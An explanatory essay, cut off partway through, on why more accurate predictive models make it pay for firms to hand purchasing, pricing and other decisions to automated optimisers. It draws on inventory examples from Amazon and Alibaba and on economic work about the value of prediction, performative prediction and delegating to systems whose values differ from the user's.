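# Why better predictive models make it pay to hand more decisions to automated optimisers

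## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies have long used software to forecast. Increasingly, they also let software act on the forecast by placing purchase orders, setting prices or adjusting cooling plants, without a person deciding each case. One explanation for the spread of this practice is that as models predict the results of actions more accurately, and predict more of them, companies gain more by letting a program choose the actions, giving it more goals and more means, and removing the slow human steps in between. This is an argument about incentives, and much of it comes from economists. Its terms are easiest to learn from the example of a shop deciding how many units of a product to order.

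### A shop's order

An exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* concerns a gift shop that must order dated silver Christmas ornaments in July. Each ornament costs the shop $55 and sells for $80. Any left over sell for $40 in January. The shop estimates that customers will want five ornaments with probability 0.20, six with probability 0.25, seven with probability 0.30 and eight with probability 0.25.

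The shop loses $15 on each ornament it orders but doesn't sell, and misses $25 of profit on each one it could have sold but didn't order. It should add another ornament to the order as long as the chance of selling it is at least 15 / (15 + 25), or 0.375. That chance is 0.55 for the seventh ornament and 0.25 for the eighth, so the shop should order seven. The expected profit from ordering seven is $149, compared with $142 for six and $144 for eight.

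A *predictive model* is a system that estimates an unknown outcome from available data, here whatever produced those four probabilities. The *objective* is the quantity that a decision is meant to raise, such as the shop's profit, or lower, as energy use or days out of stock might be for another decision. The *action set* contains the options open to the decision-maker, here the possible order sizes, and it would be smaller if the supplier sold ornaments only in boxes of four. An *optimiser* is a program that picks, from its action set, the action with the best predicted score on its objective; a few rows of a spreadsheet would be enough for the gift shop.

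Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, put the same decision in general form. A decision-maker picks an action x from a set X. The payoff u(x, θ) depends on the action and on a state of the world θ that nobody knows yet, such as demand. A prediction is a signal s that turns the prior odds of each state into better-informed odds, F(θ | s). The best action is the one that achieves

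max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s).

The three economists drop the standard assumption that the payoff function u is known. Somebody must then spend time and effort working out how much an outcome is worth when nobody has been able to write that down in advance. They call this work *judgment*. For example, a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment needs more than a good estimate of the chance of fraud. It must also know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

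The ornament calculation contains an unstated judgment of this kind, because it counts only the lost $25 when a customer is turned away. The owner may think that turning someone away in December also loses future business. If the owner values that further loss at more than $20 per customer, eight ornaments becomes the better order, even though the forecast has not changed.

Large retailers face the same difficulty. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that reorders stock for the Chinese company Alibaba on Tmall, its online shopping platform. The cost of running out is hard to quantify, partly because nobody directly observes the sales lost when a product is out of stock. Alibaba instead scores its software on how often products run out and how long stock sits in the warehouse. In one round of training, a 1% cut in the stockout rate counted for about as much as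 a two-day cut in storage time. People had to choose that weighting, since no forecast could supply it.

In the gift shop, the size of the order does not affect demand, so a demand forecast is enough to compare the options. Often, though, the action changes the outcome. In Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*, Linwei Xin, who studied an earlier Alibaba system, says that if a retailer doubles its usual order during a disruption, the supplier might take 30 percent longer and deliver a 20 percent smaller share of the goods. To compare such an action with the alternatives, an optimiser needs a model that can estimate its effects before anyone takes it.

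Most shops also order repeatedly. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one round. The decision-maker looks at current stock, past sales and the calendar, then places an order. Earlier shipments arrive, customers buy what they want as far as stock allows, and the leftovers carry into the next round. This repeated cycle of measuring, predicting, choosing and acting is a *decision loop*. A *human step* is any point at which the loop waits for a person to choose, approve, check or carry out something. *Delegation* means letting a program's choice take effect without a person deciding that case.

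### Three stages of the same loop

At first, people do both the forecasting and the ordering. Amazon's vendor managers worked this way, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by Alex Kantrowitz. The manager responsible for Tide detergent worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated a price with the brand and placed the orders.

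In the next stage, a model makes the forecast and a person decides what to order. Amazon's machine-learning team spent several years testing each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders, until the predictions were good enough to show to managers. At Alibaba, algorithms recommended order quantities, which buyers could ignore, according to *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Other retailers are only now introducing forecasting models. Stroh (2026) reports in *Macy’s rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool* that the department store chain is adding AI forecasts to its restocking and moving them from a pilot to wider use.

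Finally, the software both forecasts and places the orders. In 2015 Amazon named its project Hands off the Wheel, and managers were now supposed to let the system do the ordering. Alibaba tested a system in which the algorithm's recommendation was final. This is delegation as defined above. Writers on AI also draw the line here between tool AI, which shows options and leaves every action to people, and agent AI, which carries out the actions it selects.

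Human judgment is still needed when a machine places the individual orders. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) point out in *Artificial Intelligence* that a machine can handle both the prediction and the decision only if someone can specify the desired action for every prediction that might come up. Somebody still has to decide how much avoiding a stockout is worth, but they do so beforehand, for a whole class of orders.

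Many arrangements fall between a person approving every decision and a person approving none. *Flowr* (2026), a design for running supermarket supply chains with AI, includes a program that drafts purchase orders for people to review. The program is instructed to flag a product for human attention if confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier scores above 0.80 for reliability, or if demand has jumped more than 40% above its four-week average. At the delivery company DoorDash, software now automates 90% of purchasing for the DashMart stores and employees handle the exceptions it flags, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026). A person can also step in on a schedule. In one arrangement that Baek and colleagues tested, a language model placed every order and the human player could offer strategic guidance every four rounds.

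### The four premises

The case for expecting loops to move along this path, and for expecting software to take on more once they have, rests on four premises:

1. Better prediction raises the payoff from acting on predictions.
2. A model that covers more variables makes it pay to put more objectives and more actions under one optimiser.
3. As the machine's part of the loop improves, human steps make up more of the delay, cost and error that remain.
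4. Competitors who remove those human steps gain on competitors who keep them.

The conclusion is that delegation tends to widen.

The argument starts from Agrawal and colleagues' observation that a prediction is worth nothing unless some decision uses it. They give the example of a car that can predict a collision a fraction of a second before a human driver would. The early warning is worth more if the response is fast, so automating the prediction makes it more valuable to automate the brakes too. Another of their examples is a pen-like probe that predicts, during brain surgery, whether a patch of tissue is cancerous. The surgeon still decides what to cut, but makes better decisions with the probe. Acting on predictions can therefore become more valuable while a person still makes every decision, so the argument needs its other premises to show why more decisions should go to automated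 optimisers.

The premise about wider models concerns decisions that affect one another. In another of the MIT OpenCourseWare exercises, a newsstand sells three journals. Order quantities calculated separately for each journal total 241 copies, but there is room for only 200. Someone has to trade the journals off against each other, and a program with a demand forecast for all three can do this in one calculation. If the program also had a forecast of how sales respond to price, it could choose prices as well as quantities.

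Suppose a forecast takes two days to prepare and a human buyer's approval takes one. If software cuts the forecasting to a minute, the approval goes from a third of the wait to nearly all of it. Dropping the approval would therefore save the firm a larger share of the remaining time, even though the buyer works as fast as before.

These three premises would apply even to a firm without rivals. Competition matters for a firm that would rather keep its people in their current roles. *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times, described Amazon's need for fewer retail staff as a decided advantage over Walmart and Target, which were spending heavily to catch up.

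"Tends to widen" describes a direction. Nothing in the four premises fixes how fast delegation widens or where it stops.

### What widening consists of

Delegation can widen in three ways, and a firm can choose any of them without the others.

A company can hand over more decisions. At Alibaba, the algorithms worked best for slow-moving goods, which took up buyers' time and contributed less to daily sales. Xin's example is the toilet brush, as opposed to toilet paper. Alibaba had the algorithms manage all such goods, and by November 2021 they were restocking more than half of all Tmall products, Chicago Booth reports. By October 2025, a single model set the reorders for everything that Alibaba itself sells on the platform, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. That model replaced older algorithms, though, so its expansion is evidence that one optimiser was applied to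 more products, not that buyers gave up more decisions.

A firm can also give the software more objectives and let it control more variables in each decision. A program that controls only the order quantity can respond to a glut of handbags by ordering fewer. If it also controls the price, it can mark them down, but someone must then tell it how to weigh profit margin against storage space. Amazon set out to automate forecasting, pricing and purchasing, and later automated parts of marketing and negotiation. Brands that wanted to run a short promotion used to talk to their vendor manager. Later, they entered the offer in an online portal, where software determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many units it would buy.

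A company can also hand over more decisions by having people check less, while keeping the products and levers the same. Amazon's managers could at first override the system easily, for instance when a brand told them about a coming advertising campaign. Later they had to justify an override, according to the Los Angeles Times, and TheWrap adds that some interventions needed a more senior manager's approval. In a system like *Flowr*, the change could be as small as lowering the confidence threshold from 0.70 to 0.60, so that the software flags fewer orders for a person to check.

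### What "economically natural" means

This kind of widening is *economically natural* if each party who can take the next step has a reason to take it, even if their reasons differ and nobody wants the overall result. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager at Amazon, recalled that management saw expensive employees spending a lot of their time on work that software could do. The employees were happy to hand over tedious inventory spreadsheets, according to the Los Angeles Times. Then, at a meeting about targets for the project, one employee asked whether they should all be looking for different jobs, since they were working themselves out of the ones they had. The room laughed, but the presenter eventually conceded that there would be less for people to do.

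Calling an outcome economically natural does not imply approval, since the outcome can still be bad for the people who helped to bring it about or for outsiders who had no say in it. Nor does it mean the outcome is inevitable, because there can be a stronger reason against a step than for it. Some of those reasons are mundane. Xin remarked of the Alibaba system, for example, that suppliers may find it "weird" to have no person on the other side of a deal.

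## What a more accurate prediction is worth, and when accuracy misleads

If the gift shop knew in July exactly how many customers would want an ornament, it would order that number, and its expected profit would rise from $149 to $165. A perfect forecast would therefore be worth $16 a season. A forecast that never changed the shop's order from seven would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

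The first premise, that better prediction makes acting on predictions more valuable, generalises this calculation. It holds when the decision-maker has a forecast of the outcome that matters to the decision. Several well-known failures of predictive software come from accurate forecasts of a different outcome.

### A safe action and a risky one

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, work out the value of prediction in a very simple setting before they add human judgment and the limits of human attention. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which yields S, and a risky one, which yields R in good conditions and r in bad ones, where R > S > r. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, so the risky action yields (R + r)/2 on average. The economists assume this is less than S, so someone with no forecast chooses the safe action.

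Now add a forecasting system that reveals the true conditions with probability e and otherwise reveals nothing. When the decision-maker learns that conditions are good, the risky action is best and pays R. In every other case the safe action is best. The expected payoff is

S + (e/2)(R − S).

If R = 100, S = 60 and r = 0, a decision-maker with no forecasting system (e = 0) expects a payoff of 60. A system that reveals the truth half the time (e = 0.5) raises this to 70, and one that always reveals it (e = 1) raises it to 80. The bad payoff r does not appear in the formula because a decision-maker who takes the risk only when conditions are sure to be good never receives it.

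Better prediction also leads people to take more risks. The decision-maker in this example never takes the risky action without a forecast, but takes it half the time with a perfect one. The payoff, which was always 60, is now either 60 or 100, so it varies more even as its average rises.

Suppose now that a forecast of good conditions, which so far has always been correct, is right only with probability a. Acting on it then pays 100a on average, which beats the safe 60 only if a is above 0.6. For a system that always issues a forecast, improving a from 0.5 to 0.6 does not raise the expected payoff, because a sensible decision-maker ignores the forecast and takes the 60. Improving a from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the expected payoff from 60 to 65.

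A model can therefore improve for years before one more modest improvement makes it worth acting on. Amazon tested its models for years before showing managers any predictions, which fits this pattern. The threshold matters even more once a program acts alone. A program that takes the risky action whenever good conditions are forecast would average 55 when a is 0.5, which is worse than having no forecast.

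Agrawal and colleagues also consider a developer who must choose between frequent forecasts and reliable ones. With the payoffs above, a system that always issues a forecast and is right 75% of the time when it forecasts good conditions adds 7.5 to the safe payoff. A system that issues a forecast only half the time, but is right 95% of the time, is worth more because it adds 8.75.

### Why extra information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

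The decision-maker who ignored the unreliable forecast lost nothing by having it. The mathematician David Blackwell proved a much more general result of this kind, and his *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended it to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual interpretation, which is that adding random noise to a signal about the state of the world never makes it more useful to a lone decision-maker who revises the odds correctly and maximises expected payoff. This holds for any set of actions and payoffs, because the decision-maker can always ignore extra information.

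Blackwell's result ranks two forecasts only when one is a noisy version of the other, which is a stricter test than a higher accuracy score. If a building has a fire on one day in a hundred, a broken alarm that never sounds is right on 99% of days. An alarm that sounds at every fire, and also on 5% of the other days, is right on only about 95%, but almost any owner would prefer it. A firm that buys the model with the best average score may likewise get the less useful one.

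The result also depends on there being only one decision-maker. Bertschinger and colleagues illustrate this with two competing manufacturers. To put numbers on their example, suppose that both firms can produce at no cost, and that the price starts at $120 and falls by $1 for each unit they make between them. If they choose their quantities at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns $1,600. Now suppose that one firm chooses first and the other sees that choice before making its own. The leader makes 60 units, and the follower's best reply is to make 30, which earns it $900. The follower is $700 worse off despite having more information, because the leader knows that the follower will see its choice and respond to it.

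More information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, according to *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020). In other games it can hurt some or even all of the players. Competing retailers are not usually in a zero-sum game, since they can all lose from a price war. The premise that more accurate predictions help whoever uses them is therefore safest for decisions that rivals do not respond to.

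The decision-maker must also interpret the information correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) examines agents who revise their beliefs in ways that break the rules of probability. For such agents, there is no general guarantee that a better signal leads to better choices. A buyer who overreacts to every new forecast could do worse with more forecasts. Software can apply the rules of probability consistently, but this helps only if its starting probabilities are sound.

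### A warning that comes too late for a person

Nothing so far favours a machine over a person, since either could act on the forecast. In their 2019 article, Agrawal and colleagues list four direct effects that cheaper prediction can have on work:

1. Machines take over the prediction itself, such as forecasting demand or guessing which job applicants will do well.
2. Automating the prediction makes it more worthwhile to automate the decision that follows.
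3. Better predictions make people more productive at decisions they still take, as with the surgeon and the cancer probe.
4. Lower uncertainty makes new kinds of decision practical. The economists could find few concrete examples of this in 2019.

The second effect matters most for delegation. In the earlier car example, a warning half a second before impact comes too late for a driver who needs a second to react, but automatic brakes can still use it.

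The safe-and-risky model can express this with one addition. Suppose that only a share h of the forecasts arrives early enough for a person to act on. The person's expected payoff is S + (eh/2)(R − S), while that of a machine that acts instantly is S + (e/2)(R − S). The gain from automating the action is the difference,

(1 − h)(e/2)(R − S).

Suppose R = 100 and S = 60 as before, and half the forecasts arrive too late for a person to act on. If the system reveals the truth 40% of the time, the expected payoff is 64 when a person decides and 68 when the machine does. If it reveals the truth 80% of the time, the payoffs rise to 68 and 76. The better forecasts help the person too, but they double the value of automating the action from 4 to 8.

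When every forecast arrives in good time, h equals 1 and the difference is zero. The gift shop, for example, has all of July to decide on its order. Better prediction makes the order more profitable but doesn't by itself give the shop a reason to let software place it. For slow decisions like this one, the case for delegation depends on other factors, such as the cost of the buyer's time.

The examples Agrawal and colleagues collected are mixed in this way. Kira Systems sold software that scans contracts and predicts which clauses matter, but lawyers still made the decisions, as regulation required. Google's Smart Reply suggested three possible answers to an email and let the user pick one. Within weeks of becoming a default setting in 2018, it was generating 10% of all Gmail replies. For an executive assistant whose task is to draft replies for someone else to approve, the same feature automates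 the whole task. The economists looked at several hundred AI start-ups and reported seeing very few whose products unambiguously replaced labour.

### Accurate under present practice, wrong about a new action

The model of safe and risky actions assumes that the forecast is about the conditions that determine each action's payoff. Real predictive models usually learn from records of what happened under existing practice, so they can predict very accurately what will happen if that practice continues and still be badly wrong about what will happen if it changes.

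*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

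One of the readable rules produced by a separate program was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned. Pregnant patients, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care. The researchers used logistic regression, although it was less accurate, because they could read and correct it.

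Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable type of model on the records of 9,847 of these patients, and it reproduced the asthma pattern. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. Caruana later pointed out in a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), that the model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the care they actually get, but a doctor choosing the care must repair the model first.

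*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that checking whether a model stays accurate once doctors use it can fail to catch such errors. In the paper's hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best outlook. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

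Suppose, for example, that 70% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy, while 50% of those with fast tumours survive with it and 30% without. Before the change, everyone receives radiotherapy, and the model correctly predicts survival rates of 70% and 50%. Afterwards, only patients with slow tumours receive it, and the rates are 70% and 30%. The policy causes 20 more deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast tumours. Yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, so its AUC rises.

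Checking calibration instead would reveal the change in this example, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the simple treatment policies they study, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, so it was no use for the decision. A helpful model can also appear to get worse. If it flags people at high risk of a heart attack and treatment then prevents the attacks, its predictions will look wrong, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw it.

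To choose well, a decision-maker needs to know how much an action would change the outcome. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, measured how much this knowledge matters, using an experiment with more than 53,000 college students in New York. The City University of New York and the design firm ideas42 sent randomly chosen students text and email reminders to renew their federal financial aid applications before a deadline. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%.

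Athey and colleagues then asked which students a college should contact if it could contact only half of them. Choosing students by the estimated effect of the reminder achieved about 68% of the benefit of reminding everyone, where choosing at random would have achieved about half. Choosing the students predicted to be least likely to apply did very poorly, because they were not the ones a text message would sway.

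Ordinary outcome predictions were still useful in this study. The best policy combined a prediction of who would apply anyway with a simple model of how the reminder changed those odds, and it achieved around 75% of the full benefit. It prioritised students who were neither nearly certain nor very unlikely to apply. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) gives a stronger example, an advertising dataset in which predicting who would buy was a better way to choose whom to target than directly estimating the advertisement's effect. The people likely to buy were also the people the advertisement influenced, and purchases are much easier to predict than changes in purchases.

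These studies narrow the first premise but do not overturn it. A company gains from better predictions of what its actions will do, but it cannot assume that a model that predicts outcomes better will also predict those effects better. One way to improve predictions of effects is to experiment, for example by sending college students reminders at random or varying a shop's prices. Caruana and colleagues note that doctors usually cannot ethically vary care in this way and must learn from the data they have.

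### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a model trained on the results of past actions can go out of date as soon as people start using it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a loan applicant it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves wrong, as when drivers crowd onto the route recommended by a traffic prediction and jam it (Hardt, 2026, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*).

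The usual remedy is to collect new data, retrain the model and repeat. Suppose that an applicant's chance of default is 8% plus one fifth of the risk the bank predicts. If the bank first predicts 8%, it will observe a default rate of 9.6%. It retrains, predicts 9.6%, and observes 9.92%. The process settles at 10%, where prediction and outcome agree.

At that point the bank's model is exactly right, and retraining would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. But the prediction itself causes two of those ten percentage points. The bank could not discover this by comparing the forecast with the outcomes. It would have to know what happens to similar applicants at a lower interest rate, which is again a question about the effect of an action.

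A stable model is also not always the most accurate one. In a coin-flip example from the same paper, the chance of an event depends partly on the prediction. If the chance is 60% plus one fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the stable prediction is 62.5%. Yet a prediction of about 66.7% has a lower average squared error, even though the event then happens only 63.3% of the time. The exaggerated prediction moves the chance further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A developer who looks only for the lowest error can therefore end up with a model that makes people more predictable, whether or not that is good for them.

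Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. Without these conditions, it may never converge. Hardt's newer result covers models that strongly influence what they predict. He assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video on a platform that promotes whatever it predicts people will watch.

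Suppose people would watch a certain video for two minutes on its merits, plus a minute and a half for every minute the platform predicts they will watch. With ordinary retraining, the prediction rises from 2 minutes to 5 to 9.5 and keeps growing without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. If the penalty is twice the strength of the feedback, as he suggests, the prediction settles at 0.8 minutes.

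That figure is much too low, since people will watch for 3.2 minutes. But if the feedback is equally strong for every video, the predictions still rank the videos correctly by quality, which may be all the platform needs. If some videos respond more strongly to promotion than others, the ranking can be wrong too.

A firm can often keep a performative model stable by retraining it, but stability does not guarantee a good result. To choose the most profitable interest rate, a bank needs to model how the rate affects repayment. An optimiser can use this kind of model, so performativity is as much a reason to model the effects of actions as an objection to acting on forecasts.

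### Decisions about people

The objections are strongest when a system predicts somebody's future. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then make decisions about them based on those predictions. They found 47 examples in a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages. They examined eight closely, including systems that help decide who gets bail, a job interview or a loan, and whom social workers investigate.

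They identify seven flaws that they believe better engineering cannot easily fix:

- A good prediction can lead to a bad decision. A court that sets a high bail because it predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely.
- Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict something else. Optum's ImpactPro used healthcare costs to stand in for healthcare needs, although people with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest.
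- The people in the training data may differ from the people the system is used on. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment used 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and courts detained too many people.
- Some futures are hard to predict by any method. Epic, a healthcare technology company, claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for its tool for predicting sepsis. A 2021 study of the tool measured 0.63.
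- A system can work less well for some groups than for others, and one that passes a statistical test of fairness can still reinforce old inequalities. Oregon abandoned a tool for screening families after critics reported racial bias in a similar one.
- People may have no way to challenge a decision. A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and the scandal led the cabinet to resign.
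- People change their behaviour to suit the rule. A proposed score for allocating donated kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant.

Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws. Their point about appeals also affects how much money automation saves. SCOR, an insurer, advertises that people underwrite fewer than 5% of applications to its Velogica life-insurance system. If a company has to pay staff to hear appeals properly, it loses some of the saving that made automation attractive.

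The critique is about individuals, who have rights and may change their behaviour to get a better outcome. Much of it does not apply to stocking toilet brushes, but two of the flaws do. Alibaba's software optimises stockout rates and storage times, which are only proxies for what the company wants. A demand model trained on data from ordinary years may also fail in a crisis.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, show that problems remain even when a model predicts the right thing. They imagine a school that can offer some students extra help before a final exam and trains a model to predict whom the help will benefit. Choosing students this way maximises the number of successes but ignores how much passing would matter to each student and how the benefits are spread. Some of the chosen students may turn the offer down, leaving places empty, and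 others may learn to look like good candidates. The school must decide what it values besides accurate predictions.

### Training a model on the human's own priorities

If accuracy is the wrong target, the human's priorities can be built into the model from the start, but a common way of doing this can backfire, as Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found when they tested it in *Misaligned by Design*.

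Their main example is detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Missing a case is far worse than raising a false alarm, and the economists suppose it is 99 times as bad. Engineers often put such a ratio into the loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce, so that errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much as other errors. Autor and colleagues compared this with training the same network on an ordinary loss function, which ignores the ratio, and then adjusting its predictions to account for the ratio.

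The weighted penalty was the measure for both methods, which should have favoured the network trained on it. Across five runs, that network's loss averaged 0.805, while the loss of the network trained neutrally and adjusted afterwards averaged 0.749, about 7% lower. The neutral method also did better for three other chest conditions and on two standard sets of photographs. The final diagnoses differed less, and for two of the chest conditions their average quality was the same under both methods.

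The economists explain this by separating two tasks that training combines: learning what an image shows and choosing what to report. For a network that must report pneumonia or no pneumonia under the 99-to-1 penalty, the report that minimises the expected penalty is about 92% if the evidence in an image supports a 10% chance of pneumonia, and 99% if it supports a 50% chance. Because these reports are so similar, telling the two images apart does little to reduce the expected penalty, and the network learns less about them.

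The priorities still have to be applied at some point. Without the later adjustment, the neutral network did significantly worse on the weighted penalty than the network trained with the weights. The results come from image classification, and the economists allow that weighted training might do better where the early learning is very easy. Still, the results support keeping the forecast separate from the valuation, as the gift shop did when it estimated demand before asking how bad it would be to run out. This separation makes it easier for a firm to delegate more, because it can use one forecasting model for several decisions and change the values without retraining.

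### Delegating to an accurate system with different values

But a system's values may differ slightly from its user's. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when greater accuracy makes up for this difference. People already make this kind of trade-off when they hire financial advisers, whose fees they would rather not pay.

In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so if she decides for herself, she always opens it. She could instead let Bob decide. He knows more because he first learns one of the two values not in the box.

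If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave the box closed if he learned that the 8 was not in it, since the remaining values average −1, and open it otherwise. Alice would then get 2.33 on average, so his extra information would be worth 0.33 to her. But whenever the box is opened, Bob gets Alice's payoff plus a private amount that is equally likely to be +4 or −3. If the amount is +4, he always opens the box. If it is −3, he opens it only when he knows that the −5 is not inside. Alice's average falls to 1.92, slightly less than she would get by herself, so she should not delegate.

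If Bob's values were closer to Alice's, with a private amount anywhere between −1.5 and +1, he would make the same choices as a Bob who shared her values exactly, and she would get the full 2.33. A difference in values reduces what she gets only when it is large enough to change a choice. For a particular kind of decision, she may be able to judge that the difference is too small to do that.

Alice cannot make the same judgment about every possible decision. If Bob gets a bonus of only 0.2 for opening boxes, he will choose correctly about this box, but he will also open a box whose contents average −0.1. Herrmann and colleagues use the term "universal delegation" for the case where Alice prefers Bob's choice in every possible decision. They prove that this can happen only if learning what Bob believes and wants would lead her to agree with his preferences, which requires near-perfect alignment.

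The standard is demanding, since a company might delegate a thousand decisions, lose a little on some of them and still come out ahead. The same paper acknowledges that a company with a reasonable idea of which decisions will arise can compare its expected results with and without delegation, and may do better with a somewhat misaligned system. The comparison becomes less dependable as the company delegates more kinds of decision, because it is less able to predict which decisions will arise.

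A system may also have options that the person lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its *reach*. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same values and the same information, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five, including the two best. If each gets one of their boxes at random, Alice expects 0.67 and Bob expects 1.9. She would gain by delegating even if he kept 1 for himself each time. Reach can also do harm, since the extra options may include much worse ones.

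The mathematics assumes that Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners with consistent preferences, and the paper acknowledges that real AI systems may not have such preferences. A person can also learn whether delegating is worthwhile by trying it repeatedly and comparing the results. Alibaba could do this with slow-moving goods, where a single bad order costs little. Trial and error is much less useful for rare decisions with very high stakes, where the person has to judge the system's values, accuracy and reach before delegating.

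## Why models that cover more variables bring more goals and actions under one optimiser

In many retail companies, one department sets prices and another decides how much stock to buy. Suppose that a shop charges a high price for a certain product and keeps a small stock of it. Its weekly profit from the product, in thousands of dollars, depends on both choices:

| | Small stock | Large stock |
|---|---|---|
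| High price | 10 | 6 |
| Low price | 7 | 14 |

If the pricing department lowered the price on its own, the small stock would soon sell out and profit would fall from 10 to 7. If the buying department ordered a larger stock on its own, much of it would go unsold at the high price and profit would fall to 6. Neither department can raise profit by changing only its own decision, so the shop keeps earning 10. An optimiser that controls both price and stock can compare all four combinations and choose the lower price with the larger stock, which earns 14.

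This is the basic reason behind the premise about wider models. If the forecasts are right, choosing two things together can never do worse than choosing them apart, because whatever pair the departments arrive at is also open to the joint optimiser. If they settle on price p* and stock q*, then

max over all (p, q) of profit(p, q) ≥ profit(p*, q*).

The two sides are always equal when the decisions don't affect each other. In the table, lowering the price alone reduces profit by 3, and increasing the stock alone reduces it by 4. If these effects added up, making both changes would leave a profit of 3, and the departments would be right to stay at 10. Choosing price and stock together raises profit here only because the lower price lets the shop sell the larger stock.

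Two department heads could work this out in a short conversation. But a company with ten such choices, each with two options, has 1,024 combinations to compare. A program can compare them only if its model predicts how the choices interact.

### When an untried combination is worth trying

The shop has never combined a low price with a large stock, so the 14 is only a forecast. Suppose that the combination might yield 2 instead, perhaps because a rival would match the price. If p is the chance of 14, trying it beats the present 10 when

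14p + 2(1 − p) > 10,

which means that p must be above two-thirds. A model that puts the chance at 60% gives the shop no reason to change anything. If a better model raises it to 80%, the combination is worth 11.6 on average and the shop should try it.

If the chance is 50%, the shop should stay at 10 unless it can learn more. A perfect forecast would let it switch only when that would raise profit, bringing its average profit to 12. That forecast is worth 2 a week to someone who can change both price and stock, but nothing to a department that can change only one of them, because it can't reach the new combination alone. Better prediction and joint control therefore make each other more valuable.

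Prediction also affects coordination because decisions based on predictions vary more (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021, *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*). A shop that orders 100 units every week lets its warehouse plan for 100. If the shop starts following a forecast, it may order 60 one week and 150 the next, and the warehouse has to adjust. The economists find that this variation makes AI harder to adopt where decisions interact, unless the company can coordinate them. If it can, the interaction becomes a reason to adopt AI across the whole system.

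A company can instead arrange its work so that decisions affect each other less, for instance by giving the warehouse spare room. Agrawal and colleagues find that this makes AI easier to adopt but loses the gains from combining decisions. Better prediction therefore doesn't always lead to a single optimiser, because some companies will find it cheaper to keep their decisions separate.

### Refineries and chemical plants

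Process industries faced this choice decades before retailers. A conventional plant has many small controllers, each adjusting one valve to hold one measurement on target, as a thermostat does. Engineers add rules by hand for cases where the controllers conflict. In the 1970s, groups at Shell Oil and the company Adersa independently developed an alternative called *model predictive control*.

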